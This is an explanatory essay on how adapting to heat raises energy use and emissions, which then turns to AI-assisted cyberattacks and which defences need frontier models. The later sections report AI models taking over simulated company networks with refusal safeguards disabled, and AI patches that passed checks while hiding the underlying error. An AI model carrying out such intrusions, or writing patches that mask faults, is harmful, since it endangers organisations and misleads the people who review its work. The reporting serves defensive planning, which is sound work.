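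In *Increased energy use for adaptation significantly impacts mitigation pathways*, Colelli, Emmerling and colleagues (2022) found a positive feedback between warming and the energy used to adapt to it. They used WITCH, a model that links the world economy, the energy system and the climate in 17 regions. In each region, an imaginary planner chooses how much to consume, invest and spend on energy over the century to make people as well off as possible. They ran the model with and without the effect of extreme temperatures on energy demand.

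Under current climate policies, that effect raises electricity demand in 2100 by 18 per cent, or 75 exajoules, and demand for liquid fuels and gas by 2.5 per cent, or 10 exajoules. It adds about 350 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by the end of the century, about 7 per cent of total emissions. Abajian and colleagues convert this study's result to a feedback of about +0.17 °C. Their own coefficient would give 0.21 °C, but a lower one makes sense here because the 350 billion tonnes already include other greenhouse gases, which the coefficient would count again. Warming in the model is about 2 °C between 2020 and 2100, so the loop gain is about +0.08.

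Until 2050, much of the extra electricity comes from fossil fuels. Under current policies, the response to warming adds about 55 gigawatts of gas, oil and coal power stations a year. Those stations can run for decades, so cooling demand in the 2030s could still cause emissions in the 2060s.

When Colelli and colleagues set a limit on total emissions, adaptation can't push emissions above it. Instead, the extra energy use makes the limit more expensive to meet and raises the model's carbon price, the charge on each tonne emitted.

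| Climate target | Carbon price in 2050 without adaptation | With adaptation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2.5 °C | $16 | $21 | about 30% |
| Well below 2 °C | $151 | $158 | 5% |

The percentages look very different, but the increase in 2050 is $5 in one case and $7 in the other.

Stronger climate policy also reduces the need for adaptation. When the model includes adaptation, holding warming well below 2 °C makes the world's electricity system $3 trillion cheaper over the century than under current policies, because people need much less cooling. If adaptation is left out of the model, the same target makes the system $5 trillion more expensive.

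### Why the estimates disagree

Most of the disagreement is about how much energy people will use. The WITCH model projects that 2100 will be about 2.4 °C warmer than the 2001–2010 average. For that much warming, the figures from Rode and colleagues imply that electricity use would rise by 11 exajoules and use of other fuels would fall by 27, whereas in WITCH they rise by 75 and 10. Differences in carbon intensity narrow the gap in emissions, because the power stations in WITCH emit only 144 grams per kilowatt-hour by 2100, whereas Abajian and colleagues kept every grid as it was in the 2010s.

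Four assumptions account for much of the gap in energy use.

- **Income.** Rode and colleagues let the response depend on income, so many poor regions hardly increase their electricity use on hot days. Colelli and colleagues used one set of percentage responses for tropical countries and another for temperate ones. A very poor tropical country therefore responds in the same proportion as a middle-income one.
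- **Mild days.** Colelli and colleagues counted only days with an average temperature below 12.5 °C or above 27.5 °C. If a spring day warms from 14 to 17 °C, people burn less gas, but the model doesn't register the saving. The researchers say that this could make them overestimate the increase in demand.
- **Factories.** Including industry raises the extra energy demand in the model from 25 to 85 exajoules. Tropical businesses burn more fuel on hot days, partly in generators that they run because the grid is unreliable, and this cancels the saving from heating homes. The data of Rode and colleagues include industry too, but they pool it with homes and offices, and the pooled data show fuel use rising only on cold days.
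- **How warming affects the economy.** In WITCH, warming makes energy less productive, so the economy needs more of it for the same output. Planners then adjust to prices and choose new power stations. Rode and colleagues did not model these decisions and instead extended the behaviour that they observed between 1971 and 2010.

The income assumption has the strongest evidence, because Rode and colleagues measured the threshold in data from rich and poor countries. An older economic model, FUND, took its energy responses from the United Kingdom alone and estimated that each tonne of carbon dioxide would cost the world $10 in extra energy spending. With global data, Rode and colleagues found a saving, mostly between $1 and $3 a tonne.

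Their data end in 2010, however, and people could start to buy cooling at lower incomes if air conditioners become much cheaper. Electricity demand would then rise more than projected. Some other studies also project higher energy demand in a warmer world, but at least one uses the same response estimates as Colelli and colleagues, so it is not independent confirmation.

Both central estimates of the loop gain lie between −0.04 and +0.08, and the check on the fuel factors supports a value near zero. Even at +0.08, the feedback would turn 1 °C of warming into only 1.09 °C.

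### Why air conditioning can add warming when the total does not

Zhang and colleagues found that air conditioning will add about 0.05 °C of warming by 2050. This is compatible with a net cooling by 2099, because the two estimates cover different things.

| Estimate | What it counts | Until | Effect on temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, total | All emissions from air conditioning, including refrigerant leaks | 2050 | +0.05 °C |
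| Zhang and colleagues, feedback | The part of those emissions due to a warmer climate | 2050 | +0.004 °C |
| Abajian and colleagues, electricity | Changes in all electricity use outside transport due to warming | 2099 | +0.06 °C |
| Abajian and colleagues, total | The same, plus changes in other fuels | 2099 | −0.12 °C |
| Colelli and colleagues | Changes in electricity and fuels due to warming, with economic effects | 2100 | +0.17 °C |

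Unlike the 0.05 °C side effect, which leaves out heating, the −0.12 °C feedback includes the heating that people no longer need.

In these estimates, warming makes people use more electricity, which adds to emissions, and the sizes of the effect are roughly compatible. In the highest scenario of Zhang and colleagues, air conditioning adds about 0.01 °C of warming over the 40 years to 2050. Its yearly emissions grow as the planet warms, so doubling the period roughly quadruples the added warming, to about 0.04 °C by 2090. That is close to the 0.06 °C that Abajian and colleagues estimate for electricity.

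Lower heating use doesn't justify an inefficient air conditioner. Milder winters cut the use of gas boilers however efficient the air conditioner is, so switching to an efficient one reduces emissions by the same amount whether or not heating use falls.

### What the net estimate leaves out

**Refrigerants.** Abajian and colleagues had no data on how each country's emissions of other greenhouse gases change. They allowed for these gases by using a warming coefficient about 1.4 times the usual one for carbon dioxide alone, since emissions of other gases tend to rise and fall with carbon dioxide emissions. This works badly for refrigerants. When a country saves more carbon dioxide on heating than it adds through cooling, the method implies that its refrigerant emissions fall too, although a hotter country will have more air conditioners and probably more leaks. Countries are also phasing out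 the worst refrigerants at different speeds, which a single coefficient cannot reflect.

The estimate excludes transport because there is too little evidence from outside the United States on how travel responds to warming, so it would miss the extra fuel used by skiers who drive further to find snow. It would probably also miss most of the electricity used for desalination, because it is based on how energy use changes with daily temperature, while cities turn to desalination after months of drought.

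If Europe burns less gas in winter, the price of gas falls and buyers elsewhere may use more, which would cancel part of the saving. The WITCH model includes price effects like this, but Abajian and colleagues' method does not.

Abajian and colleagues used each country's average emissions per unit of electricity to estimate the emissions from extra demand. On a hot evening, after solar panels stop generating, the extra power may come from a gas or coal station that emits far more than the average. At other times it may come from a cleaner source, and they could not tell whether their averages are too high or too low overall.

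The poorest households use little energy on hot days because they cannot afford cooling. The calculation includes this low energy use but not the heat they endure, so part of the favourable result depends on these households staying poor.

A rough calculation supports the conclusion of Zhang and colleagues that giving cooling to people who lack it would add little warming. If 2 billion people who now use no extra electricity on hot days began to use as much as the richest tenth, 4.6 kilowatt-hours per person on a 35 °C day, they would need about 920 terawatt-hours a year, assuming 100 such days. At 500 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, 40 years of that cooling would warm the planet by about 0.01 °C.

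## Why people adopt these defences anyway, and how the emissions can be cut

The owner of an air conditioner gets most of its protection and bears almost none of the harm from its emissions. A household that gave up its air conditioner would have a hot bedroom and make no measurable difference to the climate.

### What one household's cooling costs the world

Suppose a household uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a year for cooling, on a grid that emits 0.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Its cooling then emits half a tonne a year. The *social cost of carbon* is the money value of all the present and future harm from one extra tonne of carbon dioxide. Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) put it at $185 in *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO₂*. The household's cooling therefore does $92.50 of damage a year. Split equally among 8.3 billion people, including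 the owner, this is about a millionth of a cent each.

Hot and poor countries suffer more of the harm from emissions, and much of that harm comes late. Sukhoi (2026), in *The Social Cost of Carbon*, describes a Stanford study estimating that a tonne emitted in 1990 will do about ten times as much damage by 2100 as it had done by 2020.

If electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, the household pays $170 a year to run the machine, and will do so if the cooling is worth more than that to the people in the house. For the world as a whole, the cooling has to be worth more than $262.50. A family that values it at $200 runs the machine at a net loss to the world of $62.50. A family that values it at $1,000 also runs it, and the world gains $737.50. (The price of the machine would raise both thresholds equally.)

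### Is the protection worth the full cost?

emLab's *Is air conditioning the cure to our increasingly warmer summers?* cites a 2015 government survey in which American homes with air conditioning spent an average of $265 a year running it. At that year's prices they used about 2,100 kilowatt-hours, which at the illustration's 0.5 kilograms does about $195 of damage. Electricity and carbon together come to about $460 a home.

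At $10 million per death prevented, roughly what American agencies have used to assess regulations, preventing the 5,267 deaths a year in the Yale estimate is worth $53 billion, or about $450 for each of some 116 million homes with air conditioning. That is about as much as the electricity and the carbon cost, so better sleep, comfort and the ability to work have to justify the price of the machine, and they probably do. The benefit varies widely by region. The Associated Press reports that air conditioning saved fewer than ten lives a year in each of more than a dozen northern states, and that it saved the most in hot states such as Arizona, Florida and Texas. Valuing years of life instead of lives would lower the $53 billion figure, because heat mostly kills old people.

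The benefits of air conditioning seem to exceed the costs by much more in offices. Phelan, Phelan and Sharma, in *The value of air conditioning* (2024), simulated a small office in Phoenix with about 19 workers. Over the air conditioner's 11-year life, they estimated benefits of $493,945 and costs of $39,507, including the machine, its electricity and its carbon emissions. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption that output falls by 1 per cent for each degree above 23.9 °C, though the benefits would still cover the costs if the true effect were a twelfth of that. The calculation leaves out refrigerant leaks and any gain in health.

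The researchers repeated the calculation for Cairo, where output per person is about a fortieth of the American figure. They entered the carbon cost as 1.29 Egyptian pounds a tonne, apparently because they divided $62 by the exchange rate of 48 instead of multiplying. The correct figure is nearly 3,000 pounds. Even so, their formula gives benefits of about 240,000 pounds over the machine's life, against roughly 55,000 pounds for electricity and carbon. But adding an air conditioner at American prices raises the total cost to 880,366 pounds, far more than the benefits. Their conclusion that cooling pays overall in Cairo therefore holds only if machines cost far less there than in Phoenix, which they probably do.

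Owning an air conditioner is often worth its full cost, even when some of its use is not. A charge of $185 a tonne would add about 9 cents to each kilowatt-hour in the illustration. A family in Phoenix would keep its air conditioner at that price but might stop cooling empty rooms. The charge would also hurt families who already ration their cooling, unless the government returned the money to them.

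### When protection weakens the case for cutting emissions

A government that considers the harm to all its citizens counts more of the $92.50 than a household does. If the damage is split equally among the world's people, India's share is about $16 and the United States' is about $4. Each government still ignores most of the damage, and protecting its own citizens can lead it to ignore more.

Suppose the first unit of emissions is worth $10 to each of two countries, A and B, and the value falls steadily by $1 with each further unit. Every extra unit costs each country $1 for every unit the two have already emitted. A country emits until its last unit is worth no more than the harm that unit does to that country. A then builds defences that halve its own harm.

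| | A emits | B emits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country has defences | 3.33 | 3.33 | 6.67 |
| A halves its own harm | 6 | 2 | 8 |

Once country A has protected itself, it emits more because emissions hurt it less. Country B, now facing more danger, cuts its own emissions, but by less than A adds. *The Timing and Strategic Role of Self-Protection* (Zehaie, 2009) finds the same pattern in a more general model in which countries choose protection before they choose emissions. By protecting itself early, a country shifts the cost of later cuts to the other. Zehaie also finds that countries are more tempted to do this if they cooperate on cutting emissions but not on protection, so an agreement limited to emissions can leave the environment worse off. *Adaptation to climate change* (2016), which models a group of cooperating countries and some outsiders, likewise finds higher environmental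 costs when countries can use adaptation strategically.

The order of decisions matters. Zehaie's model fits a government that builds sea walls before it negotiates, but not a family that buys an air conditioner during a heatwave, because the family isn't trying to influence anyone's climate policy. The example also treats protection as free of emissions, whereas a country that cools itself with coal power adds directly to total emissions.

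The option of protection can also make one country's emission cuts more effective. *Adaptation to climate change can support unilateral emission reductions* (Eisenack and Kähler, 2016) takes a model by Ebert and Welsch, in which countries adapt after choosing their emissions, and lets one country choose its emissions first. Suppose country A moves first and has no defences, while country B can halve its own harm with a wall that costs $13. If A emits 4 units, B builds the wall and emits 5.33. If A emits only 2, the wall would be worth only $12 to B, so B stays exposed and limits its emissions to 4. Total emissions fall from 9.33 to 6, a drop of 3.33, although A cut only 2.

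A gives up $14 of benefit and avoids $25.60 of harm. If B kept its wall whatever A did, B would respond to A's cut by emitting 6, and A would avoid only $11.60 of harm, so A would lose money by cutting. Eisenack and Kähler's result holds only when the second country's harm function has a particular form that makes its emissions rise and fall with the leader's. Then both countries end up better off, with lower emissions and less adaptation. Bayramoglu, Finus and Jacques (2016), in *Climate Agreements in a Mitigation-Adaptation Game*, show that adaptation can also allow larger climate agreements that no member gains by leaving.

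Theory therefore doesn't settle the sign. That would take evidence on how real countries' defences respond to other countries' emissions, and laboratory games provide a little. In *To mitigate or to adapt?*, Blanco, Dutcher and Haller (2014) put 148 students into groups of four and gave each student ten tokens a round for 20 rounds. Each student risked losing 15 or 25 units. A token spent on mitigation lowered the chance of the loss by three percentage points for everyone in the group. At the higher loss, that was worth 0.75 units to the student who spent it and 3 units to the group. A token spent on private protection saved its owner up to 1.1 units, and a token the student kept earned 1.

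Each group would have done best if every student had spent eight tokens on mitigation. Students facing the high loss spent about 3.3, and those facing the low loss about 1.7. The low-loss groups also bought the most private protection, so the students treated mitigation and protection as substitutes. But every group could buy protection, so the experiment cannot show whether having that option reduced mitigation.

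### Does hearing about adaptation lower support for mitigation?

Voters might worry less about emissions once they learn that people can adapt, an effect psychologists call *risk compensation*. Alternatively, talk of sea walls and drought could make the danger more vivid and raise support for cutting emissions, which psychologists call *risk salience*.

Carrico and colleagues (2015) had people read one of several versions of a newspaper article about an irrigation technology, which was presented as a way to save resources, cut emissions or cope with drought. Political moderates who read the drought version gave climate change a higher priority and were more willing to subsidise the technology. A second experiment did not reproduce this result, and neither experiment found that reading about adaptation lowered support.

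Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, ran a similar test on 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers. Some watched a 90-second mitigation video, which presented cover crops, grown to protect bare soil, as a way to reduce climate change. Others watched an adaptation version, which presented them as a way to make their own farms more resilient, and a control group watched nothing. Support for the national agreement to cut farm emissions was 54 per cent in the control group, 66 per cent among those who saw the mitigation video and 75 per cent among those who saw the adaptation video. The gap between the two videos was not statistically significant, so either kind may have helped. The videos made no difference to how many farmers later applied for a subsidy to plant cover crops, which was about 16 per cent in each group.

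Other results point the same way but are patchy. Byfuglien and colleagues report that Urban and colleagues (2021) found a positive effect on attitudes to mitigation in two of five studies. In *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018) studied how people respond to learning what adaptation costs, and a summary by the Climate Advocacy Lab reports a possible modest rise in support for mitigation. *Support for climate change adaptation over climate change mitigation* reports that preferences between the two in the United States depend on party and on how researchers describe adaptation.

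These experiments give little reason to avoid talking about adaptation, but they do not test people who already have protection. Managers of a ski resort with a full reservoir and new snow guns may feel less urgency than someone who reads an article about snow guns, which was Aversa's worry about the industry.

### How much each change saves

People can cut a cooling machine's greenhouse gas emissions by using it less, running it on cleaner electricity and keeping its refrigerant out of the air. The table shows the illustrative household's emissions over ten years, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The household's machine holds a kilogram of R-410A, all of which eventually leaks. This refrigerant, common in home units of the past two decades, traps about 2,250 times as much heat as carbon dioxide.

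| Change | Electricity | Leaks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 2.3 | 7.3 |
| Household halves its use | 2.5 | 2.3 | 4.8 |
| Grid falls to 0.1 kg per kWh | 1.0 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Machine uses propane instead | 5.0 | almost 0 | 5.0 |
| All three | 0.5 | almost 0 | 0.5 |

No single change removes more than about 55 per cent of the emissions, but all three together remove 93 per cent. Halving use saves 2.5 tonnes on the present grid but 0.5 on the clean one, so reducing use matters most while the grid is dirty.

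### Less need for cooling

Shade works best outside the glass. Suppose a west-facing window of three square metres gets 600 watts per square metre for four hours on a summer afternoon, and two-thirds of this, or 4.8 kilowatt-hours, enters the room as heat. An air conditioner with an efficiency of 3 uses 1.6 kilowatt-hours to remove it. An outside shutter that stops four-fifths of the heat saves about 1.3 kilowatt-hours a day, or 130 over 100 sunny days, which is an eighth of the electricity the household uses for cooling. A curtain does much less because the sunlight has already come through the glass. Insulation also helps during the day, but it keeps heat in at night unless people can open the windows. The main obstacle in rented homes is that the landlord pays for shutters and the tenant gets the lower bill.

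Cities can also provide shade. According to the Associated Press, Lily Riahi of the UN Environment Programme thinks greenery saves Singapore about $35 million a year in energy costs, and says the city has lowered temperatures in some places by 8 °C. She added that green measures are not enough in severe heat and humidity, when people need air conditioning.

Raising the thermostat setting costs nothing, and Byers and colleagues found that moving from 23 to 26 °C roughly halves the growth in electricity use for cooling. In 2026, after the war in Iran caused an energy shortage, eight countries, including Bangladesh, Malaysia and Singapore, limited cooling in offices or ordered public offices to switch it off one day a week. India had already proposed limits on air conditioners themselves in 2025.

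Phelan and colleagues object to higher thermostat settings in offices. They assume that each extra degree costs the Phoenix office about $14,700 a year in lost output, more than six times the combined cost of its cooling electricity and carbon. But the studies they draw on disagree about where the losses begin. In one, people worked best at 25 °C, so a rise from 23.9 to 25 °C would cause no loss. Most of those studies also ignored humidity. A fan would recover some of any loss, because its breeze makes a room feel two or three degrees cooler, and it uses only a few per cent of an air conditioner's power. The objection is weaker still for an office so cold that its staff wear sweaters.

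### Cleaner electricity

A cleaner grid cuts emissions from every air conditioner, snow gun and desalination plant connected to it, even if their owners do nothing. The world average was about 470 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour in 2024, roughly 15 per cent below its 2007 peak. In the first half of 2025, wind and solar output grew slightly more than the world's demand for electricity, and fossil generation fell a little. The average still has to fall by about four-fifths to reach the 100 grams (0.1 kilograms) in the table. A household or a desalination company can sign a contract for renewable power sooner, although Melbourne's dispute over certificates shows how hard it is to prove that such a contract adds renewable power to the grid.

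Cooling makes the last part difficult because people want it after sunset. In 2025 India announced that half of its generating capacity did not use fossil fuels, but coal stations still supplied roughly 70% of its electricity because they run for more hours than solar panels. Batteries can store solar power for the evening, and buildings can store some of the cooling. If an office with heavy concrete floors runs its air conditioners hard at noon, the floors stay cool for hours, and the air conditioners can idle at seven in the evening, when the coal stations are busiest.

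### Less leakage

The Kigali Amendment is a 2016 addition to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. It limits how much HFC refrigerant countries may produce and import, measured by warming effect, so a country can stay within its limit by switching to gases that warm the climate less. Most rich countries had to cut their use to 40 per cent below their baseline from 2024, and must reach 70 per cent below in 2029 and 85 per cent below in 2036. China and most developing countries froze their use in 2024 and must cut it by 80 per cent by 2045. India, Pakistan and the Gulf states have until 2028 to freeze theirs.

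The treaty's scientific panel estimated in 2022 that HFCs from all uses would have added 0.3 to 0.5 °C of warming by 2100 without the amendment, and would add about 0.04 °C if countries comply. But the early limits are loose because developing countries' baselines include an allowance for the older gases that HFCs replaced, so a freeze can leave room for growth.

The amendment doesn't cover gas already inside machines. A technician could drain it when someone scraps an air conditioner, but draining takes time and the recovered gas is worth little. At $185 a tonne of CO2, the kilogram of R-410A in the table does about $420 of damage if it escapes. The scrap dealer who cuts the pipe pays none of this, so he has the same incentive as the household. Propane avoids the problem but burns easily, so safety rules limit how much an indoor machine may hold.

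### Moving heat out of the street

*Influence of air conditioning management on heat island in Paris* reports simulations of the city during the August 2003 heatwave. In one, Paris had twice as much air conditioning but sent all the waste heat underground or into the Seine. The researchers compared the simulations district by district and found that the extra warming of the street was proportional to the heat air conditioners released there. Moving half of that heat elsewhere should therefore remove about half the extra warming, however much air conditioning a district has.

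A city does this by piping cold water from a few large plants to many buildings. The pipes are expensive to lay under an old city, and they pay for themselves only where buildings stand close together. The river can also absorb only so much heat. If the Seine carries 100 cubic metres a second in a dry August, 1,000 megawatts of waste heat would warm it by 2.4 °C, which could harm fish when the water is already at its warmest.

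### Lock-in

Cooling equipment and the buildings that depend on it outlast the conditions they were chosen for. An air conditioner lasts 10 to 15 years, a power station about 40 and an office tower 60 or more. If the tower's windows don't open, its chillers may have to run even on a mild spring day to remove the heat from sunshine, people and computers, while staff in an older building next door can open a window. The tower's owners may replace the chillers four times, but the building will still be unusable without them.

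Habits last too. An opinion article in The Nation (2024), which offers no data, describes Americans who keep their windows closed all year and switch the thermostat from "heat" to "cool" in spring. Howden offers better evidence from data on individual American households. Hot weather prompts people to buy air conditioners, and their electricity demand then stays higher in later summers but not in winter. Households keep the machines even after a cool summer. The loop gain formula assumes that the response shrinks when the hazard does, so it would overstate how quickly cooling demand falls if the climate ever cooled again.

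Other defences commit their owners in the same way. Montecito agreed to take desalinated water for 50 years. A resort that has dug a reservoir for its snow guns has a reason to keep making snow as long as it physically can.

Durable equipment can also turn out to be useful, like Santa Barbara's once-idle desalination plant. Shutters, shade trees and cold-water pipes last for decades and reduce the need for electricity throughout. They are cheapest to include before construction begins, and the facade of a finished glass tower may not be able to support shutters. Much of the floor space that Indians will use in 2050 is still unbuilt, so a building code that requires shade and windows that open would have far more effect there than in Paris.

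## Which AI defences need more capable models

Some protections against AI-assisted attacks work without any AI, just as an outside shutter cools a room without electricity. Only defences that need more capable models can contribute to a feedback loop between defence and attack. The size of the response, the first link in the loop gain, therefore depends on which defences organisations choose.

AI-assisted attacks seem to be growing quickly. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) received more reports of them in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the increase may be because organisations have become better at noticing when an attacker uses AI.

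Some people already treat these attacks as a reason to buy better AI. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, argues that the United States must speed up its AI-based defence because a leading model can now carry out a whole break-in by itself. Booz Allen sells such services, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

Defence spending can also go to things other than more capable AI. Suppose a hospital spends an extra £100,000 on security after a wave of attacks. It puts £70,000 into safer logins, backups and faster software updates, £25,000 into an email filter that runs on a small model, and only £5,000, or 5 per cent, into access to a frontier model.

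### A test for each defence

To sort defences, imagine that the attacker's model improves while the defender's stays the same, and ask how much protection is lost.

| Defence | AI it needs | If only the attacker's model improves |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing software flaws | The newest, at least for the hardest flaws | Attackers find flaws that the defender missed |
| Spam and fraud filters | Some, but not the newest | Some warning signs disappear and others remain |
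| Multi-factor login, memory-safe code, air filtration | None | Little changes |
| DNA-synthesis screening | None in its basic form | The screening may need an update |

The first row has the strongest link to more capable models. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. Last year's best model can find 40 of them, and this year's can find the same 40 and 30 more. A software company that uses the old model fixes 40 flaws and leaves 30 that an attacker with the new model can find. If the company searches with the new model first and fixes everything it finds, an attacker with the same model finds little. But when a still better model arrives, the company has to search again.

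### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 to see whether AI systems could find and fix software flaws without human help. A semifinal in August 2024 cut 42 entrants to seven. In the final a year later, the seven systems worked unaided for about 143 hours on 53 tasks built from real open-source programs that hospitals and other critical services depend on.

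Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the contest's records and all seven systems. Some of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team. They report that each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 in credit for commercial AI models. The organisers planted 63 flaws, most newly written so that a model could not have seen the answers in training. A system could earn up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch that removed it without breaking the program. Late answers earned less, and a high share of wrong answers reduced a team's score.

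Together the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal they had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. Their systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, and Zhang, Park and colleagues later counted 25, of which the teams patched 12.

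DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. According to its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, this is the cost of each success, which could be a triggered flaw, a patch, a correct verdict on a bug report or a bundle of linked findings, so it is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, $82,000 of it on AI models, and patched 43 planted flaws, which comes to about $8,300 per flaw. One good system would cost less per flaw, because the teams often fixed the same ones.

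Some of the repairs were also wrong. In the two highest-scoring systems, 16 and 21 per cent of patches failed on accuracy. When Zhang, Park and colleagues tried two simpler AI patching tools on the same flaws, experts judged 38 to 46 per cent of the patches that passed every automatic check to be faulty. A typical faulty patch limited how many times a loop could run, which stopped the program from looping forever but hid the error that caused the loop. People therefore still have to review the patches, and a tool that finds more flaws gives them more patches to review.

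### How much the model mattered

The contest gives little support to the idea that defenders need the best model available. Trail of Bits, which came second, avoided expensive reasoning models and broke the work into small steps that mid-tier models could handle. Its system found 28 flaws and applied 19 patches, according to NYU Tandon's *Alum-run cybersecurity company Trail of Bits wins big*. Theori, which came third, relied mainly on Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and o4-mini and spent the least per flaw patched, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. Zhang, Park and colleagues attribute most of the gap in scores to reliability. Two of the leading systems faltered partway through, probably because one very large program filled their disks.

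Much of the search for software flaws needed no AI. Fuzzing, an older technique that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it fail, found 34 of the 63 planted flaws in a later test. It found 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. Language models helped most where an input had to follow a complicated format or satisfy a chain of conditions to reach the flaw.

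But the organisers did not choose especially hard flaws, so the result may not extend to harder ones. An old model can make up for a low success rate with more attempts. If a new model finds a given flaw half the time, five attempts give a 97 per cent chance of finding it. An old model that finds it one time in five needs about 16 attempts for the same chance, which costs about the same in total if each attempt is a third of the price. More attempts don't help with flaws the old model can never find, so whether defenders need the newest model depends on how many of those there are.

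The finalists agreed to release their systems as open source, and four did so on the day of the results. But Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OSS-CRS*, found all seven systems "largely unusable outside their original teams", because each depended on cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. They adapted the winning system to run elsewhere, and it found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects, three of them high-severity. DARPA also offered the finalists $1.4 million to work on important software. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 products and projects by March 2026.

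### How fast attacking skill rises

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures how well they can attack computer systems. One of its measures is the *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains that by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months.

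Suppose a defender's model is a year out of date. If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every 8 months, attackers with the newest model can complete tasks 2.8 times as long as the defender's model can. If it doubles every 4.7 months, they can complete tasks 5.9 times as long.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. In AISI's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Doubling every 4.7 months from there would give about 45 minutes by April 2026. Mythos Preview succeeded in every attempt at the tasks that take an expert more than eight hours. There are only six such tasks, and AISI estimated the human times for most of its tasks instead of measuring them, so the size of the jump is uncertain. AISI also limits how much text a model can process on each task, so its results understate every model's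 ability.

AISI's other measure is a *cyber range*, a simulated company network that the model tries to take over. The table shows results on two ranges.

| Range | Reported | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, 32 steps, weakly defended | April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 steps on average |
| | April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 22 steps on average, finished 3 of 10 attempts |
| | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Finished 3 of 10 |
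| | May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Finished 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, stronger security | December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Finished none |
| | December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Finished 11 of 11 completed runs |
| | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Finished 12 of 12 |

AISI spent five months building the cybersecurity test Zero Energy, and a model solved it on first use, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. The test's designers had planted no route through the network, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the models finding routes nobody had intended. The typical cost of a successful run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Matching the attacker's model is worthwhile when an older model fails outright like this, rather than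 just being slower or more expensive.

The test also left out much of what would protect a real company, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, AISI had turned off one standard Windows protection for technical reasons, and a configuration mistake let the models start further inside than intended. AISI had also disabled the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the result did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-secured organisation, but he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided.

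In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular found a smaller jump between the same two generations when it tested whether models could find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges and 39 per cent of the hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges. Defenders can use the same skill, so a software maker that stayed with GPT-5.6 Sol would miss many flaws that an attacker with GPT-6 Astra could find.

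Most organisations don't make software, though. The company that wrote a hospital's patient-records system searches it for flaws, and the hospital only installs the updates. Demand for frontier models in this kind of defence should therefore come mainly from a few thousand companies and open-source projects, even if attacks increase everywhere.

It is less clear which models defenders need to detect a break-in while it is happening. If an AI attacker works overnight at machine speed, an analyst who reads the alarm in the morning will be too late, so defenders will need some automatic response. That may require speed more than intelligence, since disconnecting a computer that starts copying the whole patient database is a simple decision. Zero Energy had no such response, so its results cannot settle the question.

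### Filters for spam and fraud

A spam filter has to estimate how likely a message is to be fraudulent, and much of the evidence is outside the text, so the filter does not have to write as well as the scammer.

Suppose one in 1,000 emails a company receives is a fake invoice. Before the filter checks an email, the odds of fraud are 1 to 999. Clumsy wording is 20 times as common in fake invoices as in real ones, so it multiplies the odds by 20. An internet address registered in the past week multiplies them by 50. Together these signs bring the odds to 1,000 to 999, a probability of about 50 per cent, and the filter holds the message for a person to check. If the scammer uses a frontier model to write flawless English, the wording is no longer evidence of fraud, and the odds drop to 50 to 999, or about 5 per cent.

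The filter has become much weaker, and a more capable language model would not bring the clumsy wording back. A different sign would restore the filter's strength. If the bank account on the invoice differs from the one the supplier has always used, and this is 20 times as common in fakes as in genuine invoices, the estimated chance that the invoice is fake returns to 50 per cent. This assumes that the signs are independent, which they seldom quite are. A small program with access to old invoices could check the account number.

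Scammers adapt to the filter too, for example by registering addresses months in advance, so it needs continual retraining. Retraining requires fresh examples of fraud, which large email providers and banks have in quantity, but not a more capable model each time scammers get one.

Detectors of AI-generated text or voices are harder to classify. They look for the generator's mistakes, and better generators make fewer. A bank that relied on detecting cloned voices would have to keep up with the best voice models and might still fail. It could instead call the customer back on a number it already has, which works however good the imitation is.

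### Protections that need no AI

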